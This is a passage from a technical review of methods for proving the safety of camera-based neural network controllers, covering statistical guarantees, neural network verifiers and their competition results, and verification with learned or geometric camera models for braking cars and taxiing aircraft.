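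The results also depend on cell size. In one comparison, halving the cell width raised the guaranteed chance of success from 0.036 to 0.9998, so a low figure may be due to a coarse grid even when the machine is safe.

The mountain car experiment used 1,008 cells and 100 noisy images per cell. The model checker guaranteed a 0.9991 chance of reaching the goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps. The reported starting states are position 0.2 at speed 0.07, the car's top speed, and position 0.3 at speed 0.06. Under the equations of motion in the state-dependent conformal study, which uses a version of the same benchmark, the car reaches the goal from either state within five steps, even at full reverse thrust, so the 0.9991 is weak evidence about the vision network.

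The reported numbers differ from what the theorems require in two ways. The theorem for a new environment requires the intervals to hold in every cell, but the reported γ comes from the median cell, so up to half of the cells may fit worse. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data make the minimum unstable. Their algorithm also divides α among the possible estimates within one cell, but not among the cells. For the intervals to hold in all 1,008 cells at once with 95% confidence, a union bound would require about 99.995% confidence in each cell.

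### Rare events

If n independent runs contain no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of failure is about 3/n. A thousand successful runs are therefore compatible with about one failure in 330, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

The choice of formula also affects how strong a guarantee the data can support. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) sample starting states and try to verify each one against every image that a learned camera model can produce. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, to estimate what share of all starting states are safe. If 1,000 states are sampled and all pass, their formula gives 95% confidence that at least 95.7% of starting states are safe. An exact binomial calculation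 from the same data raises that minimum to 99.7%.

A shortage of data is easy to notice with conformal prediction, because the formula returns an infinite bound and the proof fails, as happens with 100 runs and α = 0.001. A confusion matrix can hide the same shortage, because an error that never occurred in the data gets probability zero and the model checker treats it as impossible. Confidence intervals can prevent this only if they are also computed for errors with a count of zero. The algorithm printed in Peper and colleagues' paper computes them only for estimates that occurred at least once in a cell. With 100 images per cell and α = 0.05, an error that never occurred in the data could still have a probability of up to about 6%.

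The 3/n rule applies only to runs under the same conditions as the data. For example, three million runs on dry roads give no bound on the chance of failure on snow.

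## Verifying the vision network over a defined set of images

Even extensive testing does not show how a vision network will behave on images that were not tested. Neural network verification can determine this for any mathematically defined set of images. The engineer supplies the network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. The hard part is defining a set that contains the images a camera will actually produce and few others.

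### How a verifier works

Suppose x is a change in the brightness of one photograph, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter), and y is the resulting change in the reported distance, in metres. The network has two neurons, a and b:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, 2x − 1)
- y = a − b

The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

1. The verifier bounds each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This is too loose, because a reaches 1 only at x = 1, where b is 1 as well.
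2. It then keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Over the whole range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at least (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting gives y ≤ 0.75, which is better but still not enough.
3. It splits the range at x = 0. Below 0, both neurons are 0, so y = 0. Above 0, a equals x exactly and b is at least (2x − 1)/2, so y ≤ 0.5. Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. If the engineer had asked the verifier to prove y ≤ 0.4, it could have returned x = 0.5 as a counterexample.

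The leading verifiers apply the same steps, known as branch and bound, to networks with many layers. Each neuron that can be zero or positive within the input set may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce about a billion. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the network fails. A verifier used in a safety argument must be sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

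### Small changes to one photograph

The most common input set contains every image made by changing each colour value in one photograph by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each value may move up or down by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A classifier is locally robust if it gives the same answer for every image in this set. A colour image of 52 × 52 pixels has 8,112 values, so the set for this ε contains 3⁸¹¹² different images. A verifier can cover all of them in one proof, although there are too many to test individually.

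A network can be locally robust around an image and still label it incorrectly. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with two small classifiers that label only 60% and 62% of unaltered test images correctly. A robustness proof around a misclassified image would guarantee that the network keeps giving the wrong label.

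If the true state is known for the photograph, the engineer can compare the network's outputs with that state instead of with its original answer. A successful proof then shows that the requirement R holds for that state and every image in the set. The proof doesn't cover the same scene at dusk, and an ε large enough to include dusk would also include so many meaningless images that the proof would almost certainly fail.

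### Where the tools stand in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition that runs all verifiers on computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, came from a team at the University of Illinois. The table gives the best result by any one tool on the vision benchmarks, except for the vision transformers, where it gives the winner's result. "Refuted" means the tool found a counterexample.

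| Benchmark | Network parameters | Input values that may vary | Proved | Refuted | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO object detector | Much reduced YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
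| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 200 |
| VGG16 classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| MetaRoom (camera motion) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 100 |

Network size alone does not determine how hard verification is. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a few pixels to change. The much smaller traffic sign classifiers had no proven properties, mostly because their classifications do change under the allowed perturbations.

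The YOLO benchmark replaces YOLOv2's backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The property requires that, after small pixel changes, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. A proof therefore shows that these changes cannot make the detector miss the object. It doesn't provide the limit on distance error that the braking rule needs, and it doesn't rule out phantom detections.

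The images are also far too small for most driving or landing tasks. Shrinking the pictures in the landing dataset to 52 pixels across would make a runway 6,000 metres away about a third of a pixel wide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same reduced network, so the benchmark was no closer to a real detector than in the earlier round.

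Special training makes networks easier to verify but usually less accurate. Another benchmark in the competition uses networks trained this way. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of test images would stay correctly classified under changes of up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

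Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from fourth-placed NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases. That benchmark excludes most cases with known counterexamples, so it can't show whether ACT's extra proofs are sound.

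Rounding is another source of doubt. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues note that this difference can change the verdict in borderline cases. Their long-term goal is to require each verifier to output a proof that another program can check.

### Changes of viewpoint

When a camera turns, many pixels change at once, but only one quantity, the angle, varies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1° turn shifts objects near the centre of the image by about 17.5 pixels. A set of images that let each pixel vary independently by enough to include the new view would also include countless images that no camera could take.

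Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, therefore define the set by the camera's movement. A homography is a formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another:

H = K(R − tnᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are its rotation and movement, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface. The formula suits traffic signs, road markings and runways, provided nothing blocks the view and the engineer knows the lens distortion. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the surface need not be flat.

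The method works as follows:

1. For each pixel, the program uses the homography to express the pixel's value as a curve that depends on the camera's movement.
2. It fits straight lines above and below the curve at sampled points.
3. It calculates how steep the curve can be, and shifts the lines until they are certain to enclose the curve between the samples too.
4. It passes the lines to a verifier. Because every pixel depends on the same movement, the set excludes most combinations of pixels that could not occur in a single view.

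For sideways turns of up to 5°, the verifier proved robustness for 25 of 100 handwritten digits, 7 of 100 pictures of everyday objects and none of 100 traffic signs. It also didn't prove robustness for any of the traffic signs under the other five types of movement. However, 178 of the traffic sign checks ran out of time, so some of those classifications may be robust.

Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible. Only 16% of test images passed for movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft on approach moves far more than this. The landing domain described earlier allows a 20° range in pitch alone. Splitting a wide range into narrow ones can tighten the bounds, but it doesn't help where the network's answer actually changes. The MetaRoom benchmark has a much higher pass rate because its camera moves are tiny, such as 0.01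 millimetres or 0.00025°.

In all these tests, the right answer stays the same when the camera moves. The output of a network that estimates heading has to change with the camera's angle, so the property must relate output to input, for example |θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1° for every true heading θ in the range. This property is a perception contract. The camera's angle provides the true state, which a set of pixel changes does not include. Such properties were awkward to write in the competition's old file format. In one benchmark, based on the taxiing network, extra connections copy the inputs to the output so that a property can refer to both. The 2026 version of the format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express more kinds of arithmetic relation.

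### Every rendering of a three-dimensional scene

A Gaussian splat scene represents a real or simulated three-dimensional place as many coloured, partly transparent blobs learned from pictures. To render an image, a program projects the blobs onto the camera's image plane and blends their colours, with nearer blobs hiding farther ones. In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper limits on the colour of each pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. They prove that these limits contain every image the renderer could produce from that range.

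Depth order is one difficulty. If any of several blobs might be in front, a simple calculation treats each as the front one and makes the pixel far too bright. Li and colleagues instead compare blobs in pairs, which gives the same image for a fixed camera and tighter limits for a moving one. In an example with three blobs, this lowered the upper limit for red from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the highest value in sampled images, 0.574.

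Larger scenes gave looser limits. The gap in the table below is the average distance between a pixel's lower and upper colour limits, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. The positions are in each scene's own units:

| Scene | Blobs | Camera range | Image size | Time | Gap, computed | Gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | 10 along one axis, in 200 parts | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
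| Airport | 878,217 | 0.5 along each axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | 878,217 | 0.001 radians about one axis | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | 0.002 along each axis | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Sampling can miss extreme colours, so the true gap lies between the last two columns. For comparison, letting each colour value vary by up to 1/255 in either direction gives a gap of about 0.014. A camera rotation of 0.001 radians (0.06°) at the airport therefore produces limits about 30 times as wide as those in the vision transformer benchmark, where α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 cases undecided. Dividing the camera range into smaller parts tightens the limits but takes longer. Li and colleagues report results only for the images and leave closed-loop verification to future work.

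The set also contains only images that the scene model can render. Engineers can vary the colour, position and transparency of the blobs, for example to let the trees move by a metre, but the proof does not cover a lorry that is missing from the model. Long, thin blobs made the limits much looser, so Li and colleagues retrained one scene to avoid them.

### Output limits that matter to the controller

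A verifier also needs an output set that reflects what the controller can tolerate. Take a 45-metre runway seen from 1,000 metres in the landing images, where it is about 40 pixels wide. Let e_L and e_R be the horizontal errors in its left and right corners. If the distance estimate depends on the width, an error of 2 pixels in the width changes the distance by about 5%. Suppose the controller can tolerate that, and can also tolerate a shift of the whole runway by up to 4 pixels. The joint requirement is then

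|e_R − e_L| ≤ 2 and |e_R + e_L|/2 ≤ 4.

A verifier that checks each corner separately has to limit each error to 1 pixel, because errors of 1 pixel in opposite directions already change the width by 2 pixels. It would reject a network that shifts both corners 3 pixels to the right, although the controller can tolerate that shift.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) applies joint limits to a network that locates 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. A geometric calculation turns the keypoints into the aircraft's pose relative to the camera. Luo and Liu convert the permitted pose error into joint limits on the 46 keypoint coordinates. For each keypoint, the network produces a map of likely positions and takes the map's peak as the keypoint's location. The verifier bounds all the maps that the image set can produce and searches within those bounds for a set of maps whose peaks break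 the joint limits. The proof succeeds if it finds none. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the bounds may include maps that the network can't produce.

In one test, the image set consisted of an original photograph, a copy with a person, vehicle or similar object pasted beside the aircraft, and every blend of the two:

| Permitted pose error (rotation; position) | Passed 100 random tests | Proved jointly | Proved one by one |
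|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

Joint limits make proofs possible where separate checks prove nothing. The errors are relative to the true keypoints, so a successful proof also shows that the original answer was acceptable. But at the strictest tolerance, the most useful for manoeuvring near an aircraft, nearly 90% of cases have no proof. Some may be real failures that 100 random tests missed, and others may be due to loose bounds. Proofs were also harder when objects overlapped the aircraft. With four such objects, the joint method proved 51.6% of cases at the loosest tolerance, although all the cases passed the random tests.

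The network is small, with 64 × 64 pixel inputs and about 657,000 parameters. The image set is less realistic than it looks, because blending pictures of a scene with and without a vehicle makes the vehicle fade in and out but never moves it. The proof also covers only the keypoints. Luo and Liu convert pose limits into keypoint limits with a linear approximation, so a guarantee about pose would need a bound on that approximation's error.

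### Pose estimators with a provable error bound

Instead of verifying a finished network, engineers can design one so that its error bound is provable. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, do this for a camera that observes a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. They want an estimator whose reported pose ξ̂ satisfies

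‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ ε for every true pose ξ in a bounded region.

This has the form a controller proof needs. It applies to every pose in the region, including poses not in the training data, and could supply the ε that a measurement-robust barrier function assumes.

Santa Cruz and colleagues start with a geometric generative model, which calculates the black-and-white image that an ideal camera would record from a given pose. The model is structured as a neural network but needs no training, because its parameters come from the camera's optics and the object's shape. It projects the corners of the object onto the sensor, determines which pixels lie inside the outline, and combines the parts into one image. They use the model to generate training images for the estimator and to certify the estimator's error, but only the estimator runs in operation.

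The guarantee requires the whole object to be visible and any two poses that produce the same image to be close together. A square marker, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn, so the permitted region must exclude the extra orientations. Distance can also be ambiguous. A sign 0.75 metres wide, seen from 20 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, appears 37.5 pixels wide. Moving the camera back half a metre makes the sign's image less than one pixel narrower, so both positions can produce the same black-and-white image, in which case no estimator could tell them apart.

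Finally, the proof holds only if the recorded image differs from the ideal one by no more than a fixed number of wrong pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues extend the method to scenes with other objects by adding a certified detector and a filter that isolates the target. They also report that the estimator stayed within its certified bound on images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. Snow on the sign, worn paint or a poor conversion to black and white could still produce more wrong pixels than the proof allows. Engineers therefore still need field data to measure the number of wrong pixels, which the proof converts into a bound on the pose error.

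## Verifying the whole loop with a model of the camera

The certified pose estimator depends on a formula that gives the image for every pose. Such a formula, or a learned substitute for it, can also help to verify the whole loop. The engineer places a camera model ĝ before the vision network. It computes an image from the true state s and a few latent variables z, which stand in for the conditions e, so the command becomes

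u = π(h(ĝ(s, z))).

The image is now an intermediate result. For the taxiing aircraft, the network takes 128 pixels as input, but the composed function takes only offset, heading and two latent variables. An engineer can state a range for each of these four inputs and apply the usual tools for low-dimensional controllers. The theorem then covers every image that ĝ can produce within those ranges.

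### One step of reachability, and why the error grows

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* computes reachable sets for the taxiing aircraft as follows:

1. The program divides offsets from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30° to 30° into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by 0.47°.
2. For one cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of z.
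3. The program puts these two angles and the edges of the cell into the laws of motion, which gives a box of possible next states.
4. It marks every cell that the box touches as reachable, and repeats the calculation from those cells.

Step 3 loses the connection between a state and its command. Suppose the offset is between 0 and 1 metre and the controller halves it at each step, so the next offset is between 0 and 0.5 metres. A program that stores only the two ranges, 0 to 1 for the offset and −0.5 to 0 for the correction, adds them and gets −0.5 to 1. Its range grows to −1 to 1.25 after the second step and −1.63 to 1.75 after the third, by which time the true range has shrunk to 0 to 0.125.

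Step 4 adds a rounding error each time. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a car braking for a stopped vehicle. The cells measure 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s, and the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A car that is 59.4 to 60 metres away and moving at up to 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 centimetres before the next decision, and stops within about 3 centimetres. But 1.5 centimetres is enough to reach the neighbouring cell, so the program treats every state in that cell as reachable, including states half a metre closer to the obstacle. The same happens at each later step, and after 100 steps, or 5 seconds, the analysis cannot rule out a collision with a vehicle 60 metres away.

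Cai and colleagues reduce both errors. They attach the laws of motion to the network, so the analysis bounds the next state directly and keeps the connection between state and command. They also chain several copies of the camera model, the network and the motion into one larger network, which they call unrolling, and round to cells only after the last copy. (The program still has to analyse the shorter chains, because the machine could be unsafe at a step in between.) For the taxiing aircraft, the effect was as follows:

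| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final invariant set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for state and command | 55 | 661 | – |
| State and command connected | 40 | 383 | 51 h |
| Connected, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 h |

The set shrank by almost two thirds, but unrolling two steps took 77 times as long as analysing one. A proof may succeed only with the smaller set. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width of the cells in both directions, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

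*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* attributes most of the looseness in four control tasks to the camera model and the network, with averages of 67% to 78%, and the rest to the laws of motion. The share from the camera model and network was 36% to 62% when the starting box was 1% as wide as the full range, and 83% to 96% when it was 10% as wide. A wide box of states produces a wide range of images, which the network turns into a wide range of commands.

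### Cameras built from geometry

The most transparent camera model is a formula. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) model an ideal pinhole camera whose black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels shows only the two edges of a runway. They want to write this camera as a neural network so that an ordinary verifier can analyse it together with the controller. This is difficult because perspective requires dividing by distance, and neurons of the form max(0, x) can only add, scale and clip.

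Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, rather than by its position in metres, so the division happens before the network runs. A line between two image points crosses the side of a pixel when certain expressions have opposite signs, which max(0, x) neurons can test. The network needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 in total. The pixel grid determines every weight, so the model needs no training.

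The method divides the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and calculates how much the command may vary within each cube before the aircraft could become unsafe. A verifier then checks that the controller stays within this limit. Verification took 76 seconds per cube on average, or about 86 hours if all the cubes were checked in sequence. The property required only that the aircraft avoid one particular combination of distance, altitude and pitch over 20 steps, or 2 seconds. The camera model also has no noise, and the computation grows with the number of pixels.

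Mitra and colleagues describe a method by Habeeb and colleagues that can handle richer scenes. It keeps the camera and the scene separate and builds the scene from triangles, as 3-D design programs do. The method splits the possible camera positions into image-invariant regions, within which the camera records exactly the same image from every position. For each region, the network therefore processes only one image and returns one command. The difficulty is that the number of regions is limited only by the number of possible images, which is 2²⁵⁶ even for a black-and-white image of 16 × 16 pixels. The largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. A later version groups images into "interval images", which give each pixel a range of values, and can handle much larger problems.

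In many scenes, the objects move in different ways. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut out each object with a mask, move it as the state requires and blend it back into the picture. With one object, each pixel becomes

αY + (1 − α)B,

where Y is the colour of the moved object, B is the background, and α is the moved mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. One of their tasks is a swinging arm with two links. The second link turns about its own joint and also travels with the end of the first. For each pixel, the program computes upper and lower limits that depend linearly on these movements, then passes the limits through the controller and the laws of motion.

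Bounding a colour image of 100 × 100 pixels took 4 seconds for a simple pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm. The reachable sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time. For the arm, they loosened fastest at the highest resolution, but each resolution had its own controller, so resolution may not be the cause. The method also requires a scene that separates into objects whose movements are determined by the state. Simple computer drawings meet this requirement, but a street scene would need masks for every vehicle, shadow and reflection.

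### Cameras learned by a generative adversarial network

Skid marks and worn paint have no simple geometry, but a network can learn their appearance from pictures. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* trains a generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator's latent variables cover differences between images from the same state, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. To make verification feasible, the paper reduces the images to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels and trains a smaller network to imitate the generator.

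With this camera model, the aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting offset if its initial heading error is small. The analysis is inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards. If the initial heading is within 10° of the centreline, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof applies only to images generated from a chosen range of latent variables. The researchers trained the generator with values from −1 to 1. After the first verification results, they noticed that values near the ends produced images with unnatural artefacts, and narrowed the range to ±0.8. This removed 36% of the possible combinations. The remaining images matched the training data about as well as the full set, but the proof no longer covers the excluded images.

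Cai and colleagues modelled the braking car's camera with a GAN that has four latent variables and produces grey images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 of them. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the others safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. The remaining 3,868 cells were neither proved safe nor found to crash.

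The controller was easier to verify when it acted five times a second instead of 20. The number of unsafe cells rose by 4.4%, but only 3.5% of cells remained unresolved. At the slower rate, the car moved further in each step relative to the size of a cell, so rounding had less effect. A slightly worse controller can therefore have more cells proved safe, which makes that number a poor way to compare controllers.

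### World models without latent variables

A world model is a network that learns to predict what a machine will observe. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* uses one without latent variables as a camera model, so each state produces exactly one image. The paper argues that a GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so an engineer who has to choose a range for them picks a wide one, and the verifier then has to consider images that the camera never takes.

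The researchers tested this on a braking car and on three standard control tasks, including the mountain car. With the same verification tool, the reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN. Part of this gain comes from proving a narrower claim. A model with one image per state has no variable for light or weather, so its proof cannot cover changes in them.

The same work also improves how a program splits a set of starting states that it cannot resolve. Splitting the widest dimension is often wasteful, because some variables hardly affect the images. Looking only at the current image is also misleading, because it does not show variables that change later images, such as the speed of a cart balancing a pole. The program therefore tries each split in a short simulation and chooses the one that changes the commands most. With the same computing time, this left 8% of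 the cart's starting states unresolved, compared with 22% when the program split every dimension. For a braking car with four uncertain quantities, 56% remained unresolved.

### World models with physical latent variables

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (September 2026) brings back the latent variables but gives each a physical meaning. For colour images of the braking task, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. The statement "for every z in the range" then means "for every height of the sun", which an engineer can compare with the operational design domain.

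The model builds an image in stages. A linear layer turns the state into a coarse grid of 4 × 4 points with 32 channels, and three further stages each double the resolution. The height of the sun enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts whole channels:

(1 + γ(z)) · F + β(z).

F is one channel of the nearly finished image, and γ and β are linear functions of z. The network then applies the same operation to the image itself. As a result, the geometry depends on the state and the appearance depends on the light. The formula can strengthen or weaken a pattern but not shift it, so some effects, such as a shadow that moves with the sun, are hard to reproduce. The network has 28,591 parameters and trained in about 30 seconds on images from 150 simulated drives.

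The researchers then applied five analyses to the 10,000 cells of the braking task. They used the GAN of Cai and colleagues for the grey images, so that the results would be comparable, and their own world model for the colour images.

| Analysis | How it works | Grey images (GAN) | Colour images (world model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Simulates thousands of random runs from each cell and looks for a crash | 3,464 unsafe | 3,498 unsafe |
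| Forward analysis | Follows a box around the possible states until the car has stopped | 2,208 safe | 305 safe |
| Adaptive refinement | Tightens the bounds and splits the cell into smaller parts | 551 safe | 156 safe |
| Symbolic analysis | Unrolls several steps and bounds them together | 3 safe | 0 safe |
| Backward analysis | Bounds the states that can lead to a crash and shows that the forward box contains none of them | 3,774 safe | 4,216 safe |
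| Unresolved | | 0 | 1,825 |

Every cell in the grey version is now classified, 65% as safe and 35% as unsafe. Of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left open, 3,867 are safe and one is unsafe. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, nearly all of them for those cells. A cell counts as unsafe if even one run from it ends in a crash, so it may also contain safe states. Most of the unsafe cells have little to do with the camera, because in about 32% of the state space even full braking at 7.9 m/s² comes too late.

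Forward analysis succeeds where the one-step method of Cai and colleagues proved nothing, because it keeps the box around each cell's states without rounding it to the grid. In this analysis, a car at 0.3 m/s stops after a few steps. The researchers don't know why unrolling decided only three cells here when it helped Cai and colleagues so much. The program tries unrolling only after the two analyses that take less computation have resolved the easier cells.

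For the colour images, the procedure resolved 82% of the cells, classifying 47% of all cells as safe and 35% as unsafe. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 remaining cells. They estimate that finishing would raise the total from 550 to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also replaced the original vision network, which uses attention layers, with a smaller convolutional one. In 10 GPU-hours, the program proved 120 cells safe with the small network and 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the small network's average distance error was 0.38 metres, more than twice the larger network's 0.17.

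The complete result for the grey images covers very little variation in appearance. Cai and colleagues describe the GAN's four latent variables as drawn from a standard normal distribution, but both analyses restrict each variable to ±0.01. All four fall inside that range in only about four in a billion random draws. "Every image the model can produce" therefore means nearly one image for each distance. In both versions of the task, the controller also receives the car's exact speed.

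### Do the model's images match the camera's?

These theorems are about the model ĝ, while the real machine uses g. Estornell and colleagues object that reachable sets computed with a learned model may therefore not contain every state the real machine can reach. Santa Cruz and Shoukry prefer a geometric model for a similar reason, since researchers have tested other models only on samples. But a geometric model doesn't remove the problem, because an ideal pinhole lacks the blur, noise and dirt of a real lens.

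*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses recall to measure how well the generator matches the training images. For each training image, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce. Recall is the fraction of training images for which the distance between the two is below a chosen limit. The measure exposed a faulty generator that produced only images from between the dashes of the centreline. However, the researchers computed recall on the images that the generator had learned from, so it does not show how well the generator matches new ones.

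*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* tests its world models on frames that were not used to train them. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical difference per pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns, and identical images score 1.

| Task | Camera model | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
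|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN (simplified) | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.85 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.90 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.45 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.71 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.49 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.82 |

The world models score better throughout and use far fewer parameters in the braking task. The braking comparison is slightly uneven, because the GANs' training images are unpublished and the colour world model received the true height of the sun for each frame. All frames come from simulators.

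A low pixel error does not bound the error in the command. An RMSE of 0.167 in an image of 1,024 pixels could mean that 28 pixels are completely wrong and the rest are perfect. If the camera has a 90° field of view, a car 20 metres away is only about 1.4 pixels wide, so a model could leave the car out and still achieve this RMSE.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* provides direct evidence from the mountain car task. The researchers trained the world model with and without an extra term that penalises differences between the controller's commands for the real image and for the generated one. Commands range from −1 to 1:

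| Camera model | Mean squared image error | Mean error in the command | Deviation from the real run, as a share of the state range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 0.0480 | 0.311 | 3.52% |
| World model without the extra term | 0.0023 | 0.248 | 3.05% |
| World model with the extra term | 0.0029 | 0.018 | 0.07% |

Without the extra term, the images were 21 times as accurate as the GAN's, but the commands were hardly better. Adding the term made the images slightly worse but the commands far more accurate. It also ties the camera model to one controller, so retraining the controller means checking the camera model again and perhaps retraining it too. These figures are averages and don't give the worst-case error.

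A theorem about ĝ would carry over to the real machine under a condition that doesn't mention pixels. For every state s in the reachable set and every condition e in the operational design domain, some z in the stated range must satisfy

|π(h(ĝ(s, z))) − π(h(g(s, e)))| ≤ δ,

and the reachability analysis must widen every range of commands by δ. Because the analysis already lets z change freely from step to step, it is enough to check this for single images. Engineers can test the condition on labelled images and use conformal prediction to choose δ, but the words "every condition" make it as hard to prove as conformance to a perception contract.

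None of the learned camera models has such a guarantee. The deterministic world model paper suggests a statistical bound on how far real and modelled runs diverge, but leaves it to future work. Neural radiance fields, networks that learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints, have the same gap. Mitra and colleagues describe a control barrier function that uses one to predict the camera's next image, and report that it does not yet include a bound on the rendering error. Abstract rendering doesn't bound the difference between its scene model and the real place either.

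Cai and colleagues concede that safety with a GAN "does not guarantee safety in the real world", but defend the approach as going beyond simulation and testing. That defence is strongest for the unsafe cells, because each comes with a starting state and a run that ends in a crash, which engineers can repeat with the real camera on a test track. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* also cites evidence that failures found in world models have occurred in real systems. There is no comparable test for a cell that is proved safe, because the analysis misses any failure that the camera model cannot depict.

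## Combining the network proof and the control proof in a theorem prover

A proof about a network and a proof about a controller usually come from different tools with different notations. Someone has to show that the property proved with one tool is the one assumed in the other. If the network works in scaled units and the control proof in metres, a mistake in the conversion can invalidate the combined result even though both proofs are correct. One remedy is to assemble the argument in an interactive theorem prover, where a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step.

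### Three lemmas and the embedding gap

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument into three lemmas. Let S be the system around a component, Ψ the safety property of the whole, and N the network. E converts physical quantities into the network's inputs, and D converts its outputs back, so the complete component is D∘N∘E (first E, then N, then D).

- System lemma: for every component with property Φ, the system S satisfies Ψ.
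- Conversion lemma: for every network with property Ξ, the component D∘N∘E has property Φ.
- Network lemma: this particular network has property Ξ.

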